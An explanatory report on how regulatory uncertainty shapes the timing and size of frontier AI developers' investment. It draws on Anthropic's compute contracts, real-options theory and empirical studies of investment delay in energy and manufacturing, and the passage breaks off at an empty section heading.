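# How regulatory uncertainty shifts the timing and scale of frontier AI investment

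## What is uncertain about AI rules, and what are firms investing in?

Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing whether or when a rule will come, how strict it will be, whom it will cover or how officials will enforce it. Economists have studied its effect on investment for decades, mostly in industries such as electricity, mining and oil, where a plant may run for thirty years and the government may change a tax or a pollution limit several times. They ask whether a company facing this uncertainty builds now, builds later, builds less, or builds something that would satisfy even a harsh rule.

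Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, now face the same choice. They include Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI and Google. These companies have to arrange computing power, or "compute", years before they use it. By November 2026 Anthropic had taken on $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about 53 times its revenue in the third quarter of that year. But governments have not settled which models developers may train, or on what terms they may release them.

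### The rules in December 2026

No US federal statute licenses frontier models, but a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models. That same month, according to the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models until 1 July. California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. However, a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties on "high-risk"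 uses. China requires security assessments and registration before many generative-AI services open to the public, and AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that the commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

### Five things a firm may not know

A firm may not know whether a rule will come at all. US developers, for example, do not know whether Congress will pass a licensing law, a law that overrides state statutes (federal preemption), or nothing.

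A firm may be sure of a rule but unsure when it will take effect. When Europe postponed its deadline, companies that had prepared for the original date had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had bet on a delay kept their money for longer.

A developer may know the date of a rule but not how strict it will be. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk but lets them choose their own thresholds. A later law could keep that approach or set a standard that some models would fail. A developer planning a model for 2029 has to guess which it will face, and the costs of the two differ greatly.

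Firms may also be unsure whether a rule will cover them. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. A smaller company can therefore know what the law requires and still not know whether it will have to comply. Legislators may also exempt existing models or data centres, a practice known as grandfathering, in which case a firm gains by having them in place before the rule takes effect.

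Finally, a firm may know what a law says but not how officials and courts will apply it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes one example, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to permit all lawful uses of its models, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated it a "supply-chain risk". In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with the company and ruled that the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Because the dispute was over how officials had used a power, a company reading the law in January 2026 would have learned little about how it would go. Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay or forgo purchases.

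These five kinds of uncertainty affect different choices. Uncertainty about a rule's date affects when a firm builds. Uncertainty about coverage gives it a reason to change what it builds, for instance by keeping a model just under a size threshold. Uncertainty about enforcement mostly affects how much margin it leaves between its conduct and the letter of the rule.

### Strict rules and unclear rules

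How strict firms expect a rule to be is separate from how unclear it is, though people often confuse the two. Suppose a company is certain that complying with a rule will cost it $100 million. If the legislature doubles the requirement and the company is then certain the cost will be $200 million, the rule has become stricter but is as clear as before.

Now suppose the legislature is considering two drafts, equally likely to pass, one that would cost the company nothing and one that would cost it $200 million. The average cost is still $100 million, but the company no longer knows what it will pay. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes outcomes more uncertain but leaves their average the same.

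Stricter rules lower the profit a company expects, so some projects stop being worth doing in any year. A wider spread between the drafts doesn't change the average profit from building today, but it gives the company a reason to wait for the vote. A company that waits can build if the cheap draft passes and drop the project if the expensive one does. Economists call the gain from keeping that choice open the option value of waiting.

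News about regulation tends to change both the expected cost of a rule and the uncertainty about that cost. If a company faced no rule yesterday, and today a bill appears with an even chance of costing it $200 million, its expected cost has risen from zero to $100 million, and the range of possible costs has widened. Either change could cause investment to fall after the bill is published. The difference matters for policy because a clear and severe law would end the delay caused by uncertainty but would not remove the cost.

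### Contracts for chips and cloud computing

Uncertainty of any kind matters most when a company cannot undo its decision. An investment is irreversible if the company cannot recover all of the money when its plans change. Frontier developers make roughly six kinds of decisions, and the earliest are the hardest to reverse.

The first and largest investments are contracts for chips and cloud computing. Anthropic disclosed its contracts on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. The filing left the total blank, and reporters' estimates differed. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put it at $542 billion or more, while *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) put seven contracts at $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable. Anthropic gave its own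 figure of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion of the latest total falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining half falls due from 2031 to 2045, when every rule described above may have changed.

How easily a firm can reverse a contract depends more on the exit terms than on the contract's size. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms of Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies as of 2 November. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) does the same for its contracts with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which rents out data centres it built for its own AI models.

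| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Pays the difference; can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and does not cure it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
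| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

The cloud contracts are nearly irreversible. If a new rule halved Anthropic's need for compute, the company would still owe the minimum. The cancellation rights in the table apply when the supplier fails, but not because a government has restricted Anthropic's models.

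The SpaceX contracts, by contrast, can be ended early. At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, they cost about $3.1 billion a month. If Anthropic gave notice on each agreement at the first opportunity, one would end in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. Even if it paid the full rate for both through May, the six months from December would cost $18.6 billion, less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion headline value.

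The exit clause has also changed. In May, when the price was $1.25 billion a month, either party could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share-sale filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings and found that by October the price had more than doubled and the earliest date for giving notice had moved from about August 2026 to January 2027. Nothing suggests that Anthropic sought the clause as protection against regulation. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX's lawyers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers because frontier compute was so scarce.

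A single developer with spare compute during a shortage can probably resell it. But if a rule curbed large training runs across the industry, the likely buyers would be cutting back at the same time, and the compute would resell for much less.

Firms also pay more for flexibility. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, at prices "significantly" above those of its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that the company blamed this compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme for most of its swing from profit to an operating loss. Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand is high, so this purchase was not a hedge against a change in the law, but a firm that wanted to hedge would pay a similar premium.

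About a quarter of the $895.4 billion looks less firmly committed. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) drew attention to $213.8 billion of arrangements that carry termination rights or depend on conditions, such as the supplier raising finance or finding a site. For example, $34.9 billion owed to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure its facility lease. Many of these conditions are outside Anthropic's control, so they make the spending uncertain without creating option value, which requires a choice about whether to spend.

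The contracts may also be less binding than they look. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investors in Anthropic as well as its suppliers (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). They might well prefer to renegotiate rather than ruin a customer they partly own, though this is untested.

### The other five decisions

Developers can commit to data centres in stages. Anthropic has begun to equip dedicated sites under a scheme called Anthropic Direct. Partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment, with payments of $125.2 billion over five years by Forlini's account. The company secures space early and puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. Chips and other gear make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, on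 Tully's figures, so securing the building first works like buying an option, leaving most of the spending undecided until late.

Even if Anthropic could get out of a data center commitment, its partners may still be bound by it. The research group Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the U.S. data center expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Roughly $35 billion of that debt pays for Google-designed chips, and the chipmaker Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of that financing if Anthropic stops paying.

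Training runs are partly reversible. Anthropic manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool", so it can halt a run and use the chips to serve customers, but it cannot recover the compute already used. A finished model keeps its value for a while if a rule delays its release, though that value shrinks as rivals catch up.

Developers can start and, in principle, stop using their own models internally at little cost, but stopping gets harder each year as they come to depend on the models. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Rules have also begun to cover internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use.

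A company that runs a model on servers it controls can easily reverse a public release by switching off access, though it loses the revenue and perhaps some customers for good. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot take them back.

Safety work, meaning tests, safeguards and the people who run them, is the smallest commitment and the easiest to stop. The risk here is that a company may build the wrong tests. Money spent on evaluations that suit California's rules is partly wasted if a federal agency later demands different ones. Companies also set their own safety commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, calls for extra measures when AI dramatically speeds up AI research, and the company said in November that it "may imminently meet" that definition.

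### Where the rules and the money meet

Most AI rules apply to the last few of these decisions, while most of the irreversible spending is in the first two. None of the US or EU rules described above caps how much compute a developer may rent. A rule on releases affects compute contracts indirectly, through revenue. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can often cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, while the company's own commitments come to about $5.9 billion a month over the coming year. If a government kept a leading model off the market, the developer's income would fall at once, but it would still owe its compute payments.

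Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same dilemma at a conference in December 2025, except that the uncertainty was about customer demand. Too little capacity would send customers to competitors, and too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth. Planning this cautiously leaves slack that would also absorb some of the damage from a bad rule.

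Economic theory predicts three responses to unsettled rules. A developer may wait, delaying irreversible decisions until it learns more. It may hurry, either to take a prize before a rival does or to get a model or data centre in place before a rule takes effect. Or it may do more for safety than any current rule requires because it cannot tell how strict future rules will be. One company can do all three at once by signing compute contracts early, holding back a release and testing the model more than the law requires.

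## When does an unclear rule make it pay to wait?

A company gains by waiting when it may learn something in the meantime that would stop it from investing. In the 1980s, several economists showed that when a company can delay an investment but cannot undo it, it should not simply invest whenever the project is worth more than it costs, as business schools have usually taught. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983) compares the extra returns from committing early with the information a company gains by waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) calculates how far a project's value should exceed its cost before a company commits. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) develops these ideas into a general theory of investment.

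### A data centre and a vote

Suppose a developer can build a data centre for $10 billion. In a year the legislature will vote on a strict rule, and the developer thinks the vote could go either way. The centre will be worth $16 billion without the rule and $6 billion with it. The developer discounts future money at 10% a year, so $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. Assume for now that discounting is the only cost of delay.

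If the developer builds today, it gets a centre worth $11 billion on average, for a gain of $1 billion. By the simple test it should go ahead.

If the firm waits for the vote, it has an even chance of building a centre worth $16 billion for $10 billion, and otherwise it builds nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $3 billion on average next year, or $2.73 billion today. That is $1.73 billion more than building now, and this difference is the option value of waiting.

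Waiting can pay even when a company loses sales by doing so. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. Building now is worth $300. Waiting a year is worth $386, even though the company gives up the first year's sales.

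The advantage of waiting doesn't depend on the developer disliking risk. Suppose it could buy fair insurance that paid it $5 billion after a bad vote and cost it $5 billion after a good one. The centre and the insurance together would then be worth $11 billion either way, and the developer would still gain $1 billion by building now, less than it would gain by waiting.

The size of the gap between the two outcomes matters a great deal. In the table below, the centre's average value is always $11 billion, but the gap is wider in each row than in the one beneath it.

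| Worth without the rule / with it ($bn) | Gain from building now ($bn) | Gain from waiting ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 / 6 | 1.00 | 2.73 |
| 14 / 8 | 1.00 | 1.82 |
| 12 / 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

In the last row, the developer would break even after a bad vote, so it has no loss to avoid by waiting and loses a little from the delay.

Waiting can be the better choice even if the strict rule is unlikely. With the original values of $16 billion and $6 billion, the developer should wait if the chance of the rule is above 12%. At 12%, building today and waiting would each gain $4.8 billion on average, nearly half the cost of the centre.

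### The bad news principle

Discounting has only a small effect on these figures, and the comparison is simple without it. Let I be the cost of the centre, G its value if the vote goes well, B its value if the vote goes badly, and p the chance of a bad vote.

- Building now gains (1 − p) × G + p × B − I.
- Waiting gains (1 − p) × (G − I).
- Waiting therefore beats building now by p × (I − B).

The good outcome, G, doesn't affect the comparison, because the developer ends up with the same centre under either plan if the vote goes well. The plans differ only after a bad vote, when a developer that built has lost I − B and one that waited has lost nothing. In the example that is half of $4 billion, or $2 billion.

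Bernanke called this the bad news principle. Willingness to invest now "depends only on the severity of bad news that may arrive", as quoted in Maoz (2004), *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. Bernanke (1980), an earlier working paper, also accounts for the cost of delay. Its rule is that a company should commit only if delay would cost it more than the chance that the commitment will soon look like a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. By this rule the developer should wait, because a year's delay costs it $0.27 billion, the discount on its expected profit of $3 billion, while the expected loss from a mistake is $2 billion.

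Once delay has a cost, the centre's value after a good vote affects the decision again, but only a little. Building now would match waiting if that value rose from $16 billion to $54 billion, or if the value after a bad vote rose from $6 billion to about $9.5 billion. A government that wants companies to build before it has settled its rules can therefore do more by limiting how bad the worst rule could be than by promising a generous one.

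Maoz drew a related conclusion about rules that affect only very profitable firms, such as a price ceiling. If the rule lowers profits only above the level at which a company would already choose to invest, and doesn't change the odds of reaching each profit level, it makes the project less valuable without changing when the company invests. On this argument, a possible tax on exceptional AI profits would delay less investment than a possible ban on releasing models, even if their expected costs were equal.

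### How large a margin?

A legislature's vote settles a rule on one day, but McDonald and Siegel studied a project whose value V rises and falls continuously, like a share price. The company can invest at any time by paying a fixed cost I, and must decide how high V should climb before it does.

Aiming for a higher value brings a larger profit but a later one. If the company plans to invest when the value first reaches V*, its profit then will be V* − I. Since it doesn't know when that will happen, it has to discount the profit by an uncertain delay, and on average this multiplies it by (V/V*)^b. The exponent b depends on interest rates and on how much the value fluctuates. The plan is worth the most today when

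V* = I × b / (b − 1)

with

b = 1/2 − (r − d)/σ² + √( [(r − d)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² ).

Here r is the interest rate and σ is volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value. The payout rate, d, is the share of the project's value that the company gives up each year by not owning the project. Because b is greater than 1, V* is always greater than I.

Pindyck sets both the interest rate and the payout rate at 4%, and McDonald and Siegel's working paper gives 20% as the volatility of the stock market. With these values, σ² is 0.04, the term in r − d disappears, and b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40% volatility, b falls to about 1.37 and the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost.

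These multiples fall quickly when delay is expensive. The table keeps the interest rate at 4% and raises the payout rate.

| Volatility | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% | Payout rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 × cost | 1.4 × cost | 1.1 × cost |
| 30% | 2.8 × cost | 1.8 × cost | 1.3 × cost |
| 40% | 3.7 × cost | 2.3 × cost | 1.5 × cost |

Waiting pays less when a project loses value with age. Under one set of assumptions in McDonald and Siegel (1982), the working-paper version, a firm should wait until a project is worth twice its cost if the project's value is steady on average. That threshold drops to about 1.2 times the cost if the value is falling by 5% a year, and to 1.04 times if it is falling by 25%. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so the "twice the cost" result probably overstates how long a developer should put off buying them.

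### Rules that change in steps

The threshold formula assumes that news arrives in a steady, endless stream. That assumption suits prices better than laws, which change on particular days, when a legislature votes or a court decides.

In the data-centre example, the formula sets the value at which to build far too high, because it works as if an equally important vote took place every year, for ever. The vote will raise or lower the centre's value by $5 billion from an average of $11 billion, or about 45%. With 45% as the yearly volatility, a 10% interest rate and no expected growth, the formula implies that the developer should wait until the centre is worth about $27 billion. But after a good vote the centre is worth $16 billion and nothing else is uncertain, so the developer should build at once.

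The risk of a sudden change can also weaken the case for waiting. McDonald and Siegel found that a 10% yearly chance of a project's value dropping to zero, as it might under an outright ban, works like adding ten percentage points to the discount rate. With 4% rates and 20% volatility, the value at which a company should invest immediately falls from 2 times the project's cost to about 1.5 times. The danger also lowers what the project is worth today, so the company may still turn it down. But waiting doesn't help, because the danger will be just as great next year and the opportunity may have gone. Likewise, a company that expects a subsidy to end suddenly may invest sooner.

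The effect of a possible ban depends on whether the uncertainty has an end date. If a ban goes to a vote next June, a company has a reason to wait until then. If officials could impose a ban on any day over the next twenty years, the company gains little by waiting.

The bad news principle applies more widely than the formula. *Real options and the universal bad news principle* extends it to Lévy processes, which are random movements that can include sudden jumps, and bases the decision to invest on how low the project's earnings might go. *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (Nguyen Huu, 2018) keeps the market's movement smooth and adds a regulator that accepts or refuses each investor at random. A refused investor can reapply immediately, so the chance that the regulator refuses everyone has no effect on the result. Real refusals matter because they last, so a company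 deciding whether to wait needs to know how likely a refusal is and how long it would last.

### Building less, or in stages

Companies can usually build part of a project. Bernanke extended the argument to investments that a company can make in any amount, and found that uncertainty makes the first investment smaller. The company should build the part it would want even after bad news and hold back the rest.

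The developer might be planning two data centres at $10 billion each. One would serve existing customers and be worth $20 billion without the strict rule and $11 billion with it. The other is the centre from the first example. The centre for existing customers would be worth building whatever the result of the vote, so the developer should build it now, for an expected gain of $5.5 billion against $5 billion if it waits. It should leave the other until after the vote. An outsider would see the developer's spending fall by half, though it had delayed only one of the two projects.

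In Pindyck's model of a firm adding capacity one unit at a time, the firm holds less capacity when demand is more uncertain, though its market value is higher because it owns more valuable options. If the firm has to build the plant all at once, uncertainty leads it to build later but larger. But in models by Hartman, Abel and Caballero that Pindyck reviews, uncertainty about prices increases investment if firms are perfectly competitive and can double output by doubling inputs. Frontier AI is a poor match for those assumptions because it has only a few developers and their models are not interchangeable.

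A company can also split one project into stages. Suppose the developer spends $2 billion on the site now and decides after the vote whether to spend the other $8 billion on chips and other equipment. If the vote goes well, it spends the $8 billion and finishes a centre worth $16 billion. If the vote goes badly, it stops and loses the $2 billion. The average gain is $1.64 billion, which is better than building everything now ($1 billion) but worse than waiting ($2.73 billion).

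Developers usually build in stages because the opportunity may not last. Land with a power connection is scarce, and if the developer thinks there is more than a 40% chance that this site will be gone in a year, buying it now beats waiting. This may be part of the appeal of Anthropic Direct, which works the same way. Investors also stage their money. According to *Meet the Father of Claude*, a note by the investment firm InterCapital, Amazon's April 2026 investment in Anthropic was $5 billion up front and as much as $20 billion more tied to milestones.

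An early stage of a project is sometimes worth paying for because of the information it produces. Pindyck changes the widget example so that the factory costs $1,200 and the company must build this year or never. Building without knowing next year's price loses $100 on average. But if the company can spend $50 on research that reveals the price, it gains $150 on average, because it builds only when the price will rise. A developer can similarly find out what compliance would cost by building and testing safeguards, though it cannot buy advance knowledge of a vote.

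Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares three choices for a business adopting AI tools: deploying them fully, running a small pilot, and waiting. The uncertainty in the paper is about how fast AI will improve. Greater uncertainty with the same average pace of improvement raises the value of both waiting and piloting and leaves the value of full deployment unchanged. A pilot beats waiting only when what the business learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Releasing a model to a few customers first could serve as a similar pilot for a developer, if it showed how officials would react.

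Leases are the other common response. Abel, Dixit, Eberly and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, found that the option to expand later generally makes a company less willing to invest now, while the option to get out makes it more willing. Suppose the developer could lease the $10 billion centre and hand it back free of charge after a bad vote. Signing today would gain $3 billion, which is $0.27 billion more than waiting. A developer that was free to wait would therefore pay a premium of at most $0.27 billion for the lease, whereas one that had to commit today would pay up to $2 billion.

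But the landlord carries the risk of the bad vote. If the returned centre would be worth only $6 billion to anyone, the landlord would lose $2 billion on average and will charge at least that much to cover it, which cancels the developer's gain. A lease helps only if the landlord can find another customer, as SpaceX said it could. A rule that hit the whole industry would leave few other customers.

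### Do the conditions hold for AI developers?

The argument for waiting holds only if the company can't recover its money once it has invested, could still invest later at a bearable cost, and will learn something useful before then.

Long compute contracts clearly meet the irreversibility condition but fit the other two much less well. Delay is expensive because demand is growing so fast. Kahn reported that Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300% in the first half of 2026, to $16.28 billion, and a company short of compute misses part of such growth. In the data-centre example, building now becomes the better plan if a year's delay would cut the centre's value by more than about 24%. Losing the capacity to a rival would cost even more.

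A short delay would not settle much either. Suppose the centre's value falls by 10% for each year that the developer puts off building. It should then wait for a vote one or two years away, but not for one three years away. And a vote in 2027 can't fix the rules for contracts that run to 2045. Bernanke (1980) points out that uncertainty which won't shrink soon has no effect on the decision to invest. Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that governments should often hold off on AI laws until they know more, and notes that companies experience this as regulatory uncertainty. The case for waiting is therefore weakest for the industry's largest and least reversible spending. In theory, we would expect developers to sign contracts now, but to seek exit clauses and staged payments.

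Training runs are easier to postpone, because the developer can use the chips for customers in the meantime. But the developer also gains less by waiting, since halting a run wastes only the computing time already used. A few months' delay makes sense if a court or legislature is about to decide whether a model of the planned size needs a licence. If no decision is close, the developer is better off starting and keeping the option to stop.

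An unclear rule gives a developer a stronger reason to delay a release if it can't withdraw the model later. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it, so it has only a weak reason to wait. But suppose a law might make developers liable for what others do with published weights, which can't be withdrawn. A developer that waits can still publish after the law is settled, but one that publishes first has no way to limit the damage if it turns out to be liable. The theory gives a strong reason to wait in this case, at least when a decision is near. How much the developer loses by waiting depends mainly on how quickly other models would make its own obsolete.

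## How much delay has been measured in other industries?

In theory, an unclear rule can make it profitable for companies to wait, but the theory doesn't establish how often they do. Economists have looked for the effect in oil drilling, power generation, manufacturing and medical devices, and most have found that companies invest less when policy is less certain. In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a commentary for the US think tank Brookings, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) called this one of the "clearest and most consistent findings" on the subject.

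The effect of uncertainty is hard to measure because news that makes policy less certain is usually also bad news. To isolate it, researchers need an event that widens the range of outcomes without changing the average (a mean-preserving spread), and few have found one.

### Policy uncertainty across the US economy

*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) compared companies' capital spending with an index of US policy uncertainty. The index combines how often certain words appear in newspapers, how many tax provisions are about to expire and how much economic forecasters disagree. The data covered 10,278 companies from 1987 to 2013, according to Szudejko's (2016) *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*.

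When the policy uncertainty index doubles, companies' quarterly investment rates fall by about 8.7% on average. A company that would have spent $100 million in a quarter spends about $91 million. The index nearly tripled during the financial crisis, and Gulen and Ion estimate that this increase explains almost a third of the 32% fall in investment at the time.

Much of the lost spending came back, which suggests that companies had delayed projects rather than cancelled them. Gulen said in Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017) that the shortfall grows for four or five quarters, and that companies then invest more to catch up. The recovery takes two to three years.

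The weakness of this approach is that the index gives every company the same score in a given quarter. Policy tends to be least certain in bad times, when companies would cut spending anyway. Karolyi pointed out in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty* that the result survived many controls for general economic uncertainty. Gulen and Ion also found a larger effect among companies whose investments are harder to reverse, as the theory predicts. But industries with heavy, specialised equipment often suffer more than others in a recession, so this doesn't settle whether policy uncertainty or the weak economy caused the cuts.

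Elections offer another test, because their dates don't depend on the economy. Tulane University's *The cost of political uncertainty* (2016) reports Candace Jens's finding that companies cut capital investment by up to 15% before elections. The developer in the data-centre example is in a similar position, knowing when the vote will be but not how it will go.

*Investment and Subjective Uncertainty*, by Bloom, Davis and colleagues, measured managers' own uncertainty using a US Census Bureau survey of about 25,000 manufacturing plants. A very large rise in that uncertainty (two standard deviations) was associated with about 6% less investment. The survey covered uncertainty in general, not uncertainty about policy specifically.

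### When only the uncertainty changes

Drilling an oil well is an almost completely irreversible investment, because the company can't recover what it spent. Kellogg (2010), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, studied 1,150 wells that companies drilled in Texas between 1993 and 2003. These were "infill" wells, which reach pockets of oil that earlier wells missed, and each was in a field with a single operator.

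Prices of oil futures and options reflect the oil price that traders expect and how much they expect it to move. Kellogg could therefore distinguish a lower expected price from greater uncertainty about the price. A one-percentage-point rise in expected volatility was associated with a 3.1% lower likelihood of drilling.

Kellogg then modelled what companies should do if they took proper account of the option to wait, and compared this with what they did. On a scale where 0 means they ignored volatility and 1 means they responded exactly as the theory recommends, the estimate was 1.04. In one of Kellogg's examples, a well costs about $413,000 to drill and should produce 17,000 barrels worth $30 each, for a profit of about $97,000. If the oil price is volatile enough, keeping the right to drill is worth $148,000, so a company that drilled immediately would lose about $51,000 in value.

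This result depends heavily on one episode. Expected volatility rose in the second half of 1998 and stayed high, while drilling fell and stayed low. When Kellogg allowed for the possibility that something else changed in July 1998, the simple correlation between volatility and drilling disappeared. The full model still gave an estimate of 1.06, but a value of 0.42 fitted the data almost as well. Kellogg found little sign that drilling sites had become worse or engineers scarcer at that time.

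In *When Do Firms Invest Green?*, Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 830 German manufacturers. They described five imaginary projects to each firm. The projects would cut carbon emissions, so they would be more profitable at a higher carbon price, the cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. The economists randomly varied the expected price, from €50 to €200, and separately varied the range around it, from complete certainty to plus or minus 100%. Managers rated how likely they were to invest, and the economists converted the ratings to a scale from −5 to +5.

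| Range around the expected carbon price | Average willingness to invest |
|---|---|
| None | +1.00 |
| ±25% | +0.65 |
| ±50% | +0.51 |
| ±75% | +0.07 |
| ±100% | −0.32 |

Each extra percentage point of uncertainty deterred managers about as much as a €1.40 fall in the expected price. They were roughly as willing to invest at a guaranteed price of €50 as at an expected price of €175 that could turn out anywhere from zero to €350.

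This study comes closest of these to testing a mean-preserving spread. But the managers were not spending real money, and widening the price range may have made the projects look less profitable as well as riskier. Dolls and colleagues told managers each project's payback time at the lowest, middle and highest prices, and payback times don't change evenly with the price. Under the economists' assumptions about energy costs, if the expected price is €175, a price of zero more than doubles the payback time, while a price of €350 shortens it by only about a third. A manager who averaged the payback times would therefore have thought the project less profitable when the range was wider.

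Market data show a similar effect. In *Carbon VIX*, Fuchs, Stroebel and Terstegge (2026) used the prices of options on European emission permits to measure uncertainty about the carbon price. When this uncertainty was 4.5 percentage points higher, companies exposed to the European carbon market reported spending €1.60 to €2.20 less on cutting emissions for each tonne they emitted, compared with an average of €18. They also found that, from 2018 to 2022, an extra percentage point of uncertainty hurt the shares of 201 companies that help others cut emissions about as much as a €0.98 fall in the carbon price.

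This figure is close to the €1.40 from the experiment, but the match is partly luck because the two studies measure uncertainty differently. Fuchs and colleagues found no such effect on shares from 2013 to 2017, when the carbon price averaged about €6. With so little money at stake, companies had little reason to wait for a clearer price.

### When a government might change its mind

Policy uncertainty is often doubt about whether a law will last. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) covers US state laws that require electricity suppliers to get some of their power from renewable sources. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. Fabrizio reasoned that investors would expect those eight states to go back on their renewable-energy laws too, and found that companies invested less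 there.

*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), an earlier presentation of the research, gives preliminary figures. After states adopted a renewable-energy law, yearly investment in new plants rose by 176 megawatts in states without a repeal and by 63 megawatts in states with one. In states with a repeal, companies also responded much less to demand created by the state's own law, but no less to demand from the surrounding region. This suggests that investors distrusted the state's law, not that they thought the state was a poor place to build.

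A history of repeals makes the future less certain, but it also makes a bad outcome more likely, which lowers the average return from building. In the data-centre example, this second effect would be like raising the chance of the strict rule rather than widening the gap between the two outcomes. So some of the missing power plants would have gone unbuilt even if nobody could have gained by waiting.

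In November 2023, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the government could not move €60 billion of unused pandemic money into its climate fund, reducing the fund from €103 billion to €43 billion. In *Investing in Transformation* (2026), the economist Sascha Steffen used a language model to classify what managers of listed companies told investors about their spending plans. He found that the green share of planned capital spending fell from about 16% before the ruling to 10.4% after it, and had not recovered by the third quarter of 2025.

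Steffen argues that the ruling damaged the government's credibility, since companies could still borrow and raise money as before. This is plausible, but the ruling also took away €60 billion that might have subsidised their projects. Some companies may have dropped projects because they lost the subsidy, not because they were waiting to see what the government would do. The study also compares German companies before and after one date, with no similar companies elsewhere to show what would have happened without the ruling.

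*Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, by Wang, Wurgler and Zhang, uses the weather in China to isolate the effect of uncertainty about subsidies. Green subsidies there rise and fall with air pollution, which depends partly on the weather. In cities where the weather made subsidies harder to predict, companies spent less on green research and applied for fewer patents. Companies don't control the weather, so their own prospects can't have caused the uncertainty.

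Dolls and colleagues also asked managers whether they trusted German climate policy. Those who found it credible rated the projects 1.35 points higher than those who did not, roughly the effect of raising the expected carbon price from €50 to €200. Because the economists couldn't assign trust at random, the difference may partly reflect other ways in which the two groups' companies differ. Managers who saw a high risk that the policy would be reversed responded about half as strongly to a higher carbon price as those who saw a low risk.

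Policy uncertainty can change the type of investment as well as the amount. In *Climate Investment Irreversibility*, Ceccarelli, Li and colleagues (2026) found that companies respond to carbon pricing mostly with steps that are fairly easy to reverse, such as changing the products they buy. Companies make more irreversible investments, such as joint ventures, when politics is more stable or carbon pricing is stricter.

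### Unclear rules and costly rules

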